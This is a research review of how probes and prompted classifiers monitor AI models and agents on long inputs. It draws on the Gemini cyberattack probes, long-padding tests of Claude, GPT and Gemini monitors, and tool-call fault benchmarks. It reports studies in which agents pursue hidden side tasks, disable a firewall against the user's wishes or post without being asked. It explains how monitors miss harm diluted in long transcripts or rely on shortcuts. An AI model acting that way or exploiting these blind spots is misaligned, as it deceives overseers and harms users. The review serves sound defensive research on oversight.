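Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash. False alarms are hard to avoid in this domain because attack requests resemble legitimate security work and even ordinary programming. The listed training set was small, with 1,928 short attacks, 1,206 short harmless prompts and 41 multi-turn attacks. The team trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the run that did best on validation data. They also used validation data to set the thresholds, and for the main comparison this data contained only short prompts.

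The long test inputs were mostly code. To make the harmless ones, the team took coding requests from real traffic, had Gemini name related GitHub repositories, and put their contents before or after each request. For the attacks, the team placed a harmful request at the start, at the end, or just before the last repository.

The table shows the main results in percent. The harmless multi-turn inputs are conversations about cybersecurity that never turn malicious.

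| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Multi-turn attacks missed | Multi-turn harmless inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 63.3 | 8.2 |
| Attention | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 35.9 | 3.3 |
| Moving average, then maximum | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 5.4 | 75.4 |
| Maximum, only at test time | 8.4 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 2.7 | 70.5 |
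| Maximum, in training and at test time | 15.3 | 0.4 | 7.8 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Rolling window | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 26.3 | 11.5 |
| Attention, trained on long inputs too | 9.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 29.3 | 4.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 13.5 | 19.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, prompted | 16.0 | 13.4 | 0.2 | 20.9 | 13.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 11.4 | 55.4 | 0.2 | 27.4 | 14.8 |

The results match the arithmetic well. The mean and attention probes detect most short attacks but hardly any long ones. According to the paper's table, the attention probe flagged none of the harmless long inputs, so its errors on long inputs are all missed attacks, although the paper's text says that attention pooling raises too many false alarms on them.

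With maximum pooling, the probe tends to flag harmless long inputs rather than miss harmful ones. Doubling the number of heads from 10 to 20 raised the false positive rate on long inputs from 7.8% to 82.1%. This is probably because each head contributes its own maximum, which can rise but not fall as the input grows, so the sum may exceed the threshold even if no single token is extreme.

The rolling-window probe keeps both errors low. Kramár and colleagues chose it for further experiments and report that their findings informed the probes Google now runs on live Gemini traffic. Its lead over the mean and attention probes is solid, since it won more than 99% of simulated repetitions of training and selection. The ranking among the best designs is not solid. The paper gives conflicting sizes for the set of long attacks, but nearly all the published miss rates are whole multiples of 1/231.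 If there were 231 attacks, the rolling-window probe missed seven and the moving-average probe missed four.

Some of the false alarms come from using one threshold for all lengths. In an appendix, Kramár and colleagues repeat the comparison with missed attacks counting one fifth as much, which favours higher thresholds. The probe that used a maximum only at test time then flagged 3.8% of long harmless inputs instead of 44.0%, and still missed only 2.2% of long attacks. But it missed 24.1% of short attacks, up from 8.4%. The new weighting may also have selected a different training run. The probe can therefore separate harmful from harmless inputs fairly well at both lengths, but each length needs its own threshold because long inputs score higher. The mean probe did not improve under the new weighting and missed every long attack.

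*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) provides some independent support for taking the maximum. It trained detectors for a different task, finding false statements in models' answers. On one model, max pooling's lead over mean pooling grew from 8.1 to 12.1 AUROC points as the average answer lengthened from 237 to 922 tokens. These answers are about a thousand times shorter than the Gemini inputs, so dilution can matter well before a transcript reaches a million tokens.

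The advantage seems specific to changes in length. When Kramár and colleagues tested the same designs on public datasets whose test texts resembled the training texts, ordinary attention pooling did as well as any other design.

### Training on long inputs

The attention probe trained on long inputs missed 1.3% of long attacks, compared with 87.9% for the one trained on short text. Attention pooling can therefore work at a million tokens if the training data make the probe learn extreme enough weights.

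Training a probe on long inputs cost 22 times as much as training on short ones. A probe needs the activations of every token, and for inputs of up to a million tokens these don't all fit in the memory of the training hardware, so the team had to build a system that moved them in and out during training. The long-trained probe's overall error, a weighted average over all nine test sets, was only slightly lower than the rolling-window probe's, at 2.4% compared with 2.6%.

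Kramár and colleagues also searched for better designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites and tests programs. It started from an attention probe, tried about 2,500 designs, and arrived at a form of maximum pooling on its own. The final design missed 4.8% of long attacks and flagged 1.7% of long harmless inputs. The paper describes it as trained only on short text. That is true of the probe's weights, but the search used some long inputs to score candidates, so this result is weaker evidence that a design can handle long text without any long data.

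Running these probes on long inputs is cheap. An attention probe doesn't have to go back over earlier tokens when a new one arrives. For each head it stores the current weighted mean A and the sum Z of all the weights so far, and updates them as

Z_new = Z + exp(a)

A_new = A + (exp(a) / Z_new) · (s − A)

A rolling-window probe stores the last ten tokens' scores and weights, plus the highest window mean so far. A probe that averages over the whole transcript stores only the running weighted mean and the total weight. Either could run continuously alongside an agent, but the whole-transcript mean becomes diluted because the total weight keeps growing and each new token moves the mean less.

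### Cascades

The probe in Kramár and colleagues' cascade has two thresholds. It labels an input harmless if the score is at or below the lower threshold, and harmful if the score reaches the upper one. A prompted Gemini model classifies everything in between. Cunningham and colleagues used a simpler cascade with one threshold. The probe clears low-scoring inputs, and a large classifier handles the rest.

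If the probe costs c₁ per input, the large model costs c₂, and the probe passes a fraction f of inputs to the large model, the average cost per input is c₁ + f·c₂. Because c₁ is tiny, the cost depends almost entirely on f. Kramár and colleagues report that a cascade of a probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost. The error bars overlap, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. They give f as 8% in one place and about 3% in another, and the lower number fits the stated cost better.

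Cunningham and colleagues also found that adding a weaker classifier improved accuracy, and they suggest this happens because the two classifiers make different mistakes. In that case, the probe removes many inputs that the large model would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly.

On long inputs, a cascade depends on the probe's pooling rule, because the large model only receives inputs the probe is unsure about. In the worked example, mean pooling diluted the harmful content so much that the 100,000-token input scored −0.99, where an entirely harmless input would score −1. No sensible lower threshold could separate the two, so the probe would confidently classify the harmful input as harmless and never pass it to the large model. The saving could also be smaller for agents. The fraction f counts inputs, so if the probe is unsure about long ones more often, the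 large model will read a larger fraction of the tokens than f.

### Multi-turn conversations remain difficult

Better pooling helped much less with attacks that develop over several turns, beginning with harmless or ambiguous questions and becoming openly malicious later. The rolling-window probe missed 26.3% of these, about nine times its miss rate on long attacks. Training on long inputs didn't help, with 29.3% missed. Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 13.5% but flagged 19.7% of the harmless security conversations.

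Two probes caught nearly all multi-turn attacks, but they also flagged more than 70% of the harmless conversations, so they were probably reacting to the subject of cybersecurity more than to malicious intent. The false positive rates are rough because they appear to come from a test set of only 61 conversations.

Both the training data and the method may contribute to the poor results. The training set included only 41 multi-turn attacks, which gave the probes few examples to learn from. A ten-token window also can't combine weak evidence from separate turns, so a probe can detect gradual escalation only if the watched model's activations at a late token already reflect the earlier turns.

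Harm in an agent transcript is often spread over many steps, but the long inputs in the Gemini study were single prompts with one harmful request in one place. Kramár and colleagues looked only at what users send to the model, not at what the model writes or does, and they say they did not investigate flagging a run partway through.

### Probes on agent trajectories

Several groups have since trained or tested probes on much shorter agent trajectories. The probes perform well on test data that resembles their training data, but their results on other data are mixed.

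In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) trained a linear probe on the activations of a general-purpose language model as it read each finished trajectory. Unlike the Gemini probes, this probe uses activations from a separate model instead of the agent, so each trajectory requires an extra pass through that model. They measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the harmful and harmless classes. With training data from all six benchmarks, the probe on Qwen3-4B scored 80.7, and a version that combined several layers scored 86.2. AgentDoG, the best guard model they compared, scored 62.3.

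They then left each benchmark out of training in turn and tested on it. The averages fell to 62.6 and 65.7, against 61.1 for AgentDoG, and the simple probe on Llama 3.1 8B scored 58.3, below AgentDoG. On ATBench, the synthetic transcripts on which chat guards did badly, the Qwen probe dropped from 93.5 to 59.8, and on another benchmark it dropped to 41.7, no better than guessing. Much of what the probe had learned was evidently specific to each benchmark.

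Jiao and Anderson's analysis suggests one reason. They built pairs of trajectories that differed only in the description of the tool the agent called, which made the call unsafe in one of them, and other pairs that differed in openly harmful content. For each type, a linear direction in the activations could rank the pairs well, but the two directions were nearly at right angles. A probe trained on harmful requests, as in the Gemini study, therefore can't be expected to detect unsafe tool use as well.

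Probes transferred much better on a narrower question. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to detect whether the latest tool result contained instructions planted by an outsider. The training data covered 8 of the 92 combinations of task suite, attack and agent instructions in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and online tasks. On 16 combinations in which the suite, attack and instructions were all new, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979 across eight models. These figures are slightly optimistic because the team used the same test data to pick the best layer for each model. A probe on Qwen3-8B also reached 0.965 on two outside benchmarks.

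These probes read the activations at a single token, just before the agent starts its next reply, instead of pooling over the transcript. They rely on the agent's attention to carry the relevant information to that token. The planted text is always in the most recent tool result, so it is unlikely to be diluted. Dong and colleagues also capped contexts at 32,000 tokens, about a thirtieth the length of the Gemini inputs.

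*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) avoids pooling in another way. The team trained probes to detect statements that a model has reason to believe are false, using about 153,000 transcripts, most of them made by adding follow-up questions to examples from existing datasets. To monitor an agent, they add a question after each tool call, such as whether the agent did anything the user had not asked for, and run the probe only on the question and a supplied answer. In two test environments where some agents pursued a hidden side task, the best probes reached AUROCs of 98.7% and 98.0%, compared with 97.7% and 97.6% for the best language models that read the agents' actions as text. Long episodes in one environment still produced false positives until the team asked more specifically about a hidden side task, so an operator would have to know what kind of misbehaviour to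 ask about.

High scores like these can come from shortcuts. Studies of planted instructions often take their harmless examples from other moments of the same attacked runs. According to *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), a probe can then rely on the position, length or formatting of a tool result instead of the planted text, and it will raise false alarms on harmless content with the same features. Testing on new tasks and attacks, as Dong and colleagues did, doesn't rule this out if the planted text arrives at similar points in all of them. Adding runs without any attack prevents the probe from relying on position, and adding harmless examples formatted like the attacks prevents it from relying on formatting. *When AUC 0.998 Is Not Enough* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for agents that operate a computer through its screen, although with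 a test set of only 20.

A probe can also rank trajectories well but fail as an alarm. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested probes on AgentDojo to see whether they could predict that an agent would carry out planted instructions, which is harder than detecting the instructions. Gao ran each test case ten times. A mean-pooled probe reached an AUROC of 0.92 on the individual runs. But with a threshold meant to allow false alarms on at most 5% of cases, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the instructions at least once. A probe that read only the last token caught two.

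Raising the allowed false alarm rate to 10% let the last-token probe catch about half of the cases, but the actual rate on the test set was 18.7%. Gao had set the threshold on 100 separate cases from the same benchmark, and calculates that chance alone would produce an overshoot this large less than 0.2% of the time. The harmless test cases must have scored higher than the harmless calibration cases, even though the agent, probe and benchmark were the same.

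## Do large general models used as classifiers avoid the problem?

Large general models probably handle long inputs better than most guard models, but they still miss more harm as transcripts grow. *Classifier Context Rot* (Martin and Roger, May 2026) tested three leading models on coding transcripts in which an agent takes a subtly dangerous action. The models missed the action 2 to 30 times as often when it came after 800,000 tokens of harmless activity as in the original transcript.

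### Why they might cope better

Guard models are language models fine-tuned mostly on short chats. A general model prompted to act as a classifier skips that fine-tuning. Its training data includes documents and code of many lengths and, more recently, agent runs, so agent transcripts are not obviously out of distribution. Leading models accept about a million tokens, several times the length of the history at the median step of a coding session. They can also reason before they answer, and the operator can describe in the prompt misbehaviour that chat guards were not trained to recognise, such as disabling a test.

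Anthropic and OpenAI both already use prompted models to flag dangerous actions by AI systems, according to *How Useful Is Cross-Domain Generalization for Training LLM Monitors?* (Martin and Roger, 2026). Google's probe study offers some support for the practice, since prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash missed a slightly smaller share of attacks in long inputs than in short ones. Anthropic also advertises that Claude Fable 5 "stays focused across millions of tokens" in long tasks.

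A large context window lets a model accept a long transcript, but the model may still use that text badly. Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that accuracy fell unevenly as inputs grew, even on tasks as simple as copying out a series of repeated words. Their employer, Chroma, sells search software that helps developers keep prompts short, so it has an interest in the result. Long-context training may also suit agents better than classifiers, because an agent needs to remember what is relevant to its next step, while a classifier has to notice one bad step among hundreds that are fine.

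### The test with 800,000 tokens of padding

Martin and Roger, of Anthropic and its fellowship programme, point out that coding transcripts often exceed 500,000 tokens, while earlier tests of agent monitoring rarely went beyond 100,000. For padding, they used real Claude Code sessions that one of them had run, which are far closer to live traffic than the Wikipedia articles used in the guard-model tests.

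The first of two tests added an openly malicious command to one of the agent's own commands in a harmless session. The added command either sent the user's data to an outside server or downloaded and ran a script. The second test joined harmless sessions to transcripts from MonitorBench, a dataset in which a coding agent switches off a firewall that it should have left alone. The firewall case is harder because the classifier has to work out that an ordinary-looking administrative command goes against what the user wanted.

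The three models were GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, each at several levels of reasoning effort. The instructions resembled those Anthropic uses to review transcripts after the fact. They listed kinds of harmful behaviour, including sabotage, deception and weakened security, and described legitimate activities that the model should not flag. The visible answer had to begin with "true" or "false".

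Martin and Roger adjusted the wording slightly for each model until the model flagged fewer than 2% of harmless transcripts. They kept each model's wording the same at every transcript length, so comparisons within a model are more reliable than comparisons between models.

With 800,000 tokens of padding, every model missed some of the firewall cases. Every model missed some openly malicious commands in long transcripts too, although the models detected the same commands much more easily in short ones. Detection also depended on where in the transcript the action occurred.

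The range of 2 to 30 times is easy to misread because each multiple depends on the model's miss rate on short transcripts. A miss rate can't exceed 100%, so it can rise thirtyfold only if the model missed at most 3.3% of short transcripts. A model whose miss rate rose from 2% to 60% would have a multiple of 30, but it would still do better on long transcripts than one whose miss rate doubled from 35% to 70%. When the starting rate is this low, the multiple is also imprecise because it is calculated from only a handful of misses.

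### How much weight the result can bear

The comparison holds the dangerous action, the model and the instructions fixed and changes only the surrounding text, so it is good evidence that these models lose recall in long transcripts. The size of the loss in live use is much less certain.

All the padding came from one person's work with one coding agent, and the subtle cases all involved a firewall. Joining transcripts also produces sessions that switch abruptly between jobs, which might distract the classifier or make the dangerous part stand out. The harm was always confined to a short stretch. Martin and Roger expect that harm spread over many steps could be even harder to detect, but they did not test this.

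The rough measurement of false positives and the bare "true" or "false" answers don't show whether padding makes a model worse at telling dangerous actions from harmless ones or just more reluctant to answer "true" about anything. If the model is just more reluctant, which would resemble the drift towards "safe" in most guard models, stricter instructions for long transcripts could recover some of the misses.

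A prompted classifier can give a graded score instead. In their cross-domain study, Martin and Roger told the model to answer 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless, and computed

score = P(1) / (P(1) + P(0))

where P is the probability that the model assigns to each answer. The method works when the model answers at once. After a stretch of reasoning, the probability of the final token no longer reflects how confident the model is, so they asked for a rating from 0 to 100. Either kind of score would let an operator set a separate threshold for long transcripts and check how many harmless ones exceed it.

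### Reasoning, reminders and repeated checks

More reasoning usually raised recall in the long-transcript tests, but not for every model. GPT-5.4 gained nothing from a larger reasoning budget on firewall cases that followed long padding, and Opus 4.6 tended not to use the extra budget. But on firewall cases with harmless sessions before and after them, Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched on performed much better than a model that answered immediately. Reasoning lets a model go back over the transcript and examine suspicious steps one by one. It helps less if the model never identifies the dangerous step as suspicious, which may be why some of the losses remained.

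Martin and Roger found that the models could identify an openly malicious command when the transcript was cut off right after it. The models could evidently recognise such commands, but missed them when more text followed. So Martin and Roger inserted a short reminder after every tool call, telling the classifier to look for malicious actions. This raised detection of the openly malicious commands, but did not help with the firewall cases when these had 300,000 tokens of harmless activity on each side.

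A reminder may help because it makes the model assess the latest step while it is still recent, and leaves a trace of that assessment that the model can use in its final verdict. That would be enough to catch a command that looks suspicious on its own. But to recognise that a command shouldn't have turned off a firewall, the model has to compare the command with the user's request, which a generic reminder doesn't tell it to do.

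More specific instructions can make a prompted classifier much more accurate, at least on short texts. In *The Oversight Gap*, Xu (2026) asked nine models whether an assistant's reply had leaked another customer's data. In the easiest version, the leaked value was obviously the wrong kind, such as a blood type in place of a delivery address. The models averaged 58.9% balanced accuracy (the mean of their accuracy on leaks and on clean replies), where guessing gives 50%. When Xu told them to check whether the value suited the field, the average rose to 83.8%. A prompted classifier may therefore miss something it could have caught if its instructions had named the check, but the operator has to know in advance which check to name.

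Martin and Roger also had the classifier judge a session at several points, each time reading everything up to that point. More frequent checks raised the detection rate, because more of the dangerous actions were recent when the classifier judged them.

Checking a session repeatedly greatly increases the amount of text the classifier must read. If a session ends at N tokens and the operator makes m evenly spaced checks, the classifier reads about N·(m + 1)/2 tokens in total. For a session of 800,000 tokens and 400 steps, checking at every step requires reading about 160 million tokens, or 200 times as many as a single check at the end. Ten checks require 4.4 million, or 5.5 times as many. Reusing the computation for the shared opening of the transcript would reduce the work. Repeated checks also produce more false alarms. At a 2% false alarm rate per check, ten checks could flag up to 20%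 of harmless sessions, though the true figure should be lower because the checks share most of their text. Cutting the transcript into pieces avoids the rereading but removes the context needed to judge a case like the firewall.

### Why fine-tuning helped mainly on near-identical tests

Because long transcripts of real misbehaviour are rare, Martin and Roger tried to train a better classifier on artificial ones. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, on two kinds of data, with inputs of 65,000 tokens.

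| Training data | Openly malicious commands | Firewall cases after padding |
|---|---|---|
| Real sessions with an invented one-line attack added | Large improvement | No statistically significant improvement |
| Mock company logs with a rule to enforce | Small improvement | Worse than before |

The first kind of training data closely resembles the first test, including its instructions. In both, somebody has added a malicious line to a session where it doesn't belong, so a model can score well by looking for commands that seem out of place. Martin and Roger suspect that the model learned to do something like this. In the firewall cases, the dangerous command belongs in its transcript, so looking for out-of-place commands helps little.

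The mock logs were meant to train the general skill of checking a long record against a rule. One set paired records of company spending with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. A program generated both the logs and the correct answers, so the data was easy to produce and its labels were reliable. But the skill hardly transferred to transcripts, and attempts to make the logs more varied did not help.

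Martin and Roger conclude that neither dataset would help a classifier much in real use. But the large improvement on the first test suggests that the model could already do more with long inputs than its answers before the training indicated, and that better data might bring out that ability.

Martin and Roger report more encouraging results from fine-tuning on shorter texts in their other paper. They trained Qwen3 models on two-message conversations, labelled by whether the user wanted help with a cyberattack. They then tested the models on agent transcripts, with new instructions to look for side tasks, sabotage and attempts to avoid oversight. Training on the conversations alone produced 75% of the improvement that came from training on agent transcripts. Training on one-token answers helped even when the model reasoned first, and raised the AUROC of the 8-billion-parameter version from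 0.84 to 0.94.

This training had side effects. A model trained to spot cyberattacks began to flag chemical harm and misinformation even when its instructions covered only cyberattacks. When asked instead whether the user in a familiar conversation was French, the model kept answering the old question. Further training on general instructions largely fixed both faults. These results don't show that the gains hold in long transcripts, because Martin and Roger excluded one available set of agent transcripts for its length.

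### Do newer models do better?

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 800,000-token test on newer models, although all three companies have released stronger ones. Tests of related skills give some idea of how the newer models might perform.

GraphWalks is a benchmark that fills the prompt with a long list of links between points and asks questions about them. Agentpedia, a secondary source that credits Anthropic's documentation, gives results for Claude Mythos 5, the less restricted counterpart of Fable 5. Its F1 score for tracing chains of links fell from 91.1 at 256,000 tokens to 79.4 at a million, while the older Opus 4.8 fell from 85.9 to 68.1. On the easier task of finding the points that link directly to a given one, Mythos 5 still scored 97.5 at a million tokens. The newer model's performance drops less than the older one's, and the size of the drop depends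 on how many pieces of information it has to combine. If classifiers follow the same pattern, newer models should catch most openly malicious commands in long transcripts but still have some trouble with subtle ones.

Studies of whether an agent completed its task have found something similar. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) covered six models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found that naming the step at which a run went wrong became harder as runs grew longer. Two large open-weight models named the exact step in fewer than 20% of software engineering runs. Deciding whether a run had failed at all was easier, and its difficulty did not depend on length. F1 was about 88% on one set of runs and 70% on another of similar length. This encouraging result may not carry over to content classifiers, because a failure usually affects everything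 that comes after it and so gives the judge many chances to notice, while a harmful action such as switching off a firewall may never come up again in the transcript.

Accuracy also depends on how the model reads the record. *AgentHorizon* (2026) had models judge long sessions of computer use, again for success at the task. GPT-5.5 reached 68.6% balanced accuracy when it got the record in a single prompt, and 80.9% when it worked as an agent inside OpenAI's Codex software. The benefit varied between models. Even the best result leaves about one judgement in five wrong, and some of the errors concern the agent's conduct as much as its success. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 passed a run in which the agent had posted to a company-wide channel without being asked.

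Xu's results show that models can respond differently to length. Xu gave seven models two runs of the same request and a rule for comparing them, then lengthened the sessions from 2 turns to 64. Five models held steady or improved by up to 9 points. The other two, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, were near-perfect on short sessions but lost up to 39 points and ended barely above chance. These are older models and the sessions are synthetic. Still, averaging all seven models would have hidden the difference between them by showing a gentle decline that no single model had.

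### Refusals also shift with length, in both directions

A general model acting as the agent can also protect against harm by refusing harmful tasks. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) measured how refusals change with context length. They used AgentHarm, a benchmark that gives an agent with simulated tools harmful tasks such as fraud or disinformation. They added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to the tasks, ranging from random tokens and fiction to Wikipedia articles related to the type of harm. They chose the easiest version of each of the 44 tasks, with detailed instructions and a hint, so that the agent's ability would not limit the results.

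When the padding was random tokens, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate on harmful tasks rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but by half according to the main text. GPT-5 refused at a high rate throughout. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused slightly less at moderate lengths, then more as the input approached its context limit.

These shifts are hard to interpret as changes in caution, because the agents also became less able to do the tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. So Grok's lower refusal rate did not mean it completed more harmful tasks. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the additional refusals. They also could not rule out that filters run by the companies providing access to the models affected the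 results.

Refusing and classifying are different tasks. An agent has to choose between helping and declining a request, and developers train it to avoid declining without good reason. A classifier only answers a direct question about somebody else's conduct, usually after the fact, so it can call an action harmful without abandoning another task. An agent that loses track of its task may also produce something that counts as a refusal, whereas a confused classifier still has to answer "true" or "false".

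The two judgements also appear to be partly separate inside the model. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) found that models represent whether an instruction is harmful mainly at its last token, and whether to refuse mainly at the tokens after it. Changing the activations along the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction could produce opposite behaviour. A model can therefore represent a request as harmful and still comply. So Grok's falling refusal rate and GPT-4.1-nano's rising one don't show whether either model would become a better or worse classifier in long transcripts.

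In each task, the relevant text must still influence the model's answer after a lot of other text. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested this in agents that work with images. Repeating the user's original request and image just before the agent decided whether to refuse reduced failures to refuse by 7.6% on average. As with the reminders for classifiers, repeating the relevant material closer to the decision helped, but most of the failures remained.

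## What changes when a classifier must read tool calls and many small steps?

Guard models trained on chat miss most unsafe agent behaviour, even in transcripts of a few thousand tokens. They handle tool calls and logs less reliably than ordinary sentences, and they have trouble detecting harm that is only apparent from a combination of steps. Tests of these problems also tend to count as unsafe some mistakes that chat guards have no rule against, so the published miss rates overstate how often the guards miss what their rules do cover.

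### Faults planted in ordinary tool-call records

Testing whether a classifier can cope with tool calls requires transcripts with known faults in known places. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), a different team from the Chen and colleagues who ran the padding tests, built such a set in April for *TraceSafe*. They had five language models work through tasks from a public test of tool use and kept only the runs without errors. An automatic check identified which kinds of fault could plausibly occur at each step of each run. Fixed code then inserted a fault by adding, replacing or deleting a field, and a language model supplied at most some wording, such as a believable name for a tool that does not exist. The team cut each record off at the edited step, because a guard should catch a bad action before it takes effect.

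The records are mostly JSON, which stores data as nested names and values. The test has about 90 records for each of twelve kinds of fault, plus a similar number of harmless ones.

| Group | Kinds of fault |
|---|---|
| Planted instructions | In a tool's description; in a tool's result |
| Leaked data | A user's personal details; an access key; internal system data |
| Unsupported details | A value with an ambiguous unit; a tool that does not exist; an invented value; an extra value nobody asked for; a value whose required type is missing |
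| Unreliable tools | An outdated version of a tool; a description that contradicts the tool's name |

Only five of the twelve concern security or privacy. The other seven are errors that might cause harm, depending on what the tool does. For example, a chat guard that allows a call to an outdated tool is still applying its rules correctly.

### Guards said "safe" and general models said "unsafe"

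Chen and colleagues tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 guards. In the simplest version of the test, each model labeled a record safe or unsafe. In another, it also received a list of risks to look for. The table shows, for some of the models, the percentage of records each one flagged. The figures for faulty records are simple averages over the twelve kinds, because the paper's own averages appear to include the harmless records in most rows.

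| Model | Faulty, no list | Harmless, no list | Faulty, with list | Harmless, with list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (guard) | 14 | 2 | 18 | 4 |
| Granite 3.3 8B (guard) | 7 | 1 | 30 | 14 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B (guard) | 4 | 1 | – | – |
| gpt-oss-120b (general) | 53 | 35 | 70 | 43 |
| Gemini 3 Flash (general) | 73 | 61 | 92 | 79 |
| GPT-5 mini (general) | 92 | 83 | 65 | 50 |
| Qwen3-14B (general) | 88 | 86 | 92 | 90 |

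The yes/no results don't support the abstract's claim that general models consistently outperform guards on these records. Without the list, balanced accuracy is 56% for Llama Guard 3 and 51% for the general model Qwen3-14B, compared with 50% for guessing. Most of the general models flagged nearly everything, and the smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, flagged every harmless record.

Some general models did much better when they had to choose between "harmless" and the four groups of fault. Qwen3-14B then classified 83% of faulty records and 84% of harmless ones correctly. GPT-5 mini did worse after the change, putting only 10% of faulty records in the right group. The published results for this version include no guards, so we can't tell from them whether guards or general models are better.

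The results for individual faults suggest that some of the misses came from the guards' rules, not the format. Llama Guard 3 flagged every record with leaked personal details, even though these records were as full of JSON as the others, so it could read the format well enough to find a kind of harm that its rules cover. It flagged 35% of records with leaked access keys and about 3% of those with planted instructions. With the list of risks, its detection of leaked keys rose to 82%, while detection of planted instructions stayed below 5%. Granite's overall detection rose from 7% to 30% with the list, which also suggests that the rules caused some misses, although its false alarms increased too.

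### Does skill with structured data matter more than safety training?

Chen and colleagues compared models' F1 on their test with the same models' scores on other benchmarks to find out what makes a model good at this task. F1 had a correlation of 0.80 with scores on a test of spotting false statements in text written from structured data, 0.63 with scores on a programming test, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to make a model break its safety rules). They conclude that a classifier has to parse a record before judging it, and that parsing is the main bottleneck.

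The correlation of 0.80 with structured data is probably real, but it rests on at most 20 models. With 20 models, its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.55 to 0.92. The interval for the 0.05 correlation with jailbreak resistance runs from roughly −0.40 to 0.48, so a moderate link is still possible. The jailbreak test also measures whether a model itself refuses, which is a different skill from recognising that someone else's action is harmful.

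A missing type or a tool that does not exist is an error in structured data, so a test with many such faults will favour models that handle that kind of data well. The result is more relevant to an operator who wants to catch malformed tool calls than to one who wants to catch an agent helping with a crime.

### Why accuracy did not fall with length

Average accuracy in *TraceSafe* stayed about the same for records of up to 22,000 characters and rose for the longest ones. Models also did better on records with 15 or more steps than on records with five. Chen and colleagues suggest that descriptions of the available tools dominate short records, and that the agent's behaviour is easier to see in longer ones because it takes up more of the text.

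This seems to contradict the padding tests. Ordinary English text of 22,000 characters has about 3,700 words, and guard models in the padding tests had lost 29 points of recall by 4,096 words. But the two tests differ in where the harm appears. Every *TraceSafe* record ends at the edited step, so the faulty action is usually the last thing the model reads. In the padding tests, models also detected harmful prompts much better at the start or end of a long input than in the middle. Chen and colleagues report that the models were best at detecting faults close to the end.

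The *TraceSafe* comparison is also less controlled, because its long and short records come from different runs with possibly different faults. More than 90% of the records are faulty, so average accuracy mostly reflects how often the models answer "unsafe". Accuracy would therefore also rise if longer records simply made the models give that answer more often.

The length result is still useful for a guard that checks each action just before the agent carries it out. The action is always at the end of such a guard's input, and several thousand tokens of earlier tool calls need not prevent the guard from finding a fault there. The result can't show how well a classifier would find the same fault if hundreds of steps followed it.

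### The same case in five formats

A cleaner way to test the effect of format is to keep the harm the same and change only how it appears. In *UNIGUARD*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) took 1,000 cases from public chat-safety datasets, keeping the user's prompt and the assistant's reply where the source had them. A language model rewrote each case in three versions: a longer conversation, the record of one agent, and the record of several agents working together.

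They also looked at how the smallest Qwen3Guard model represents these texts internally. Safe and unsafe cases formed fairly separate clusters when written as prompts and replies, but were mixed together when written as conversations and agent records. A text's nearest neighbour was another version of the same case only 3% of the time. This is good evidence that the model organises texts partly by format, although the rewriting may also have changed some of the content.

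The team also measured calibration, which is how well a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They sorted the answers into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total. On ordinary prompt and reply benchmarks, the small Qwen3Guard model had calibration errors of 2 to 9 percentage points and F1 scores of 66 to 86. On ATBench's synthetic agent transcripts, its calibration error was 49 points and its F1 was 10. A model that called every transcript safe with 99% confidence would have about the same error if half of them were unsafe. Llama Guard 3 and a larger Qwen3Guard had errors of 39 and 35 points.

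Such confident mistakes are a problem for cascades, because the cheap classifier never passes them on to the stronger model.

After fine-tuning on the rewritten cases, the small model's F1 on ATBench rose to 66.4. A classifier that labels all 1,000 ATBench transcripts unsafe gets the same F1, with a precision of 49.7% and a recall of 100%. The score alone is therefore not enough to show that the model learned to tell safe transcripts from unsafe ones.

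### When every step is harmless on its own

Even a classifier that reads each tool call correctly can miss harm that depends on how steps relate to each other. Suppose an agent at a clinic opens either Anna's or Ben's test results, then sends the open file to either Anna or Ben. Sending Anna's results to Anna is fine, but sending them to Ben is a privacy breach. Each of the four possible steps can be part of either a harmless session or a breach.

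A classifier that scores each step separately can't solve this, whatever scores it gives. Let a and b be the scores for opening Anna's and Ben's file, and a′ and b′ the scores for sending the open file to Anna and to Ben. Suppose it adds the two scores from a session and raises an alarm above a threshold T. To catch both breaches it needs

a + b′ > T and b + a′ > T

and to pass both correct sessions it needs

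a + a′ ≤ T and b + b′ ≤ T

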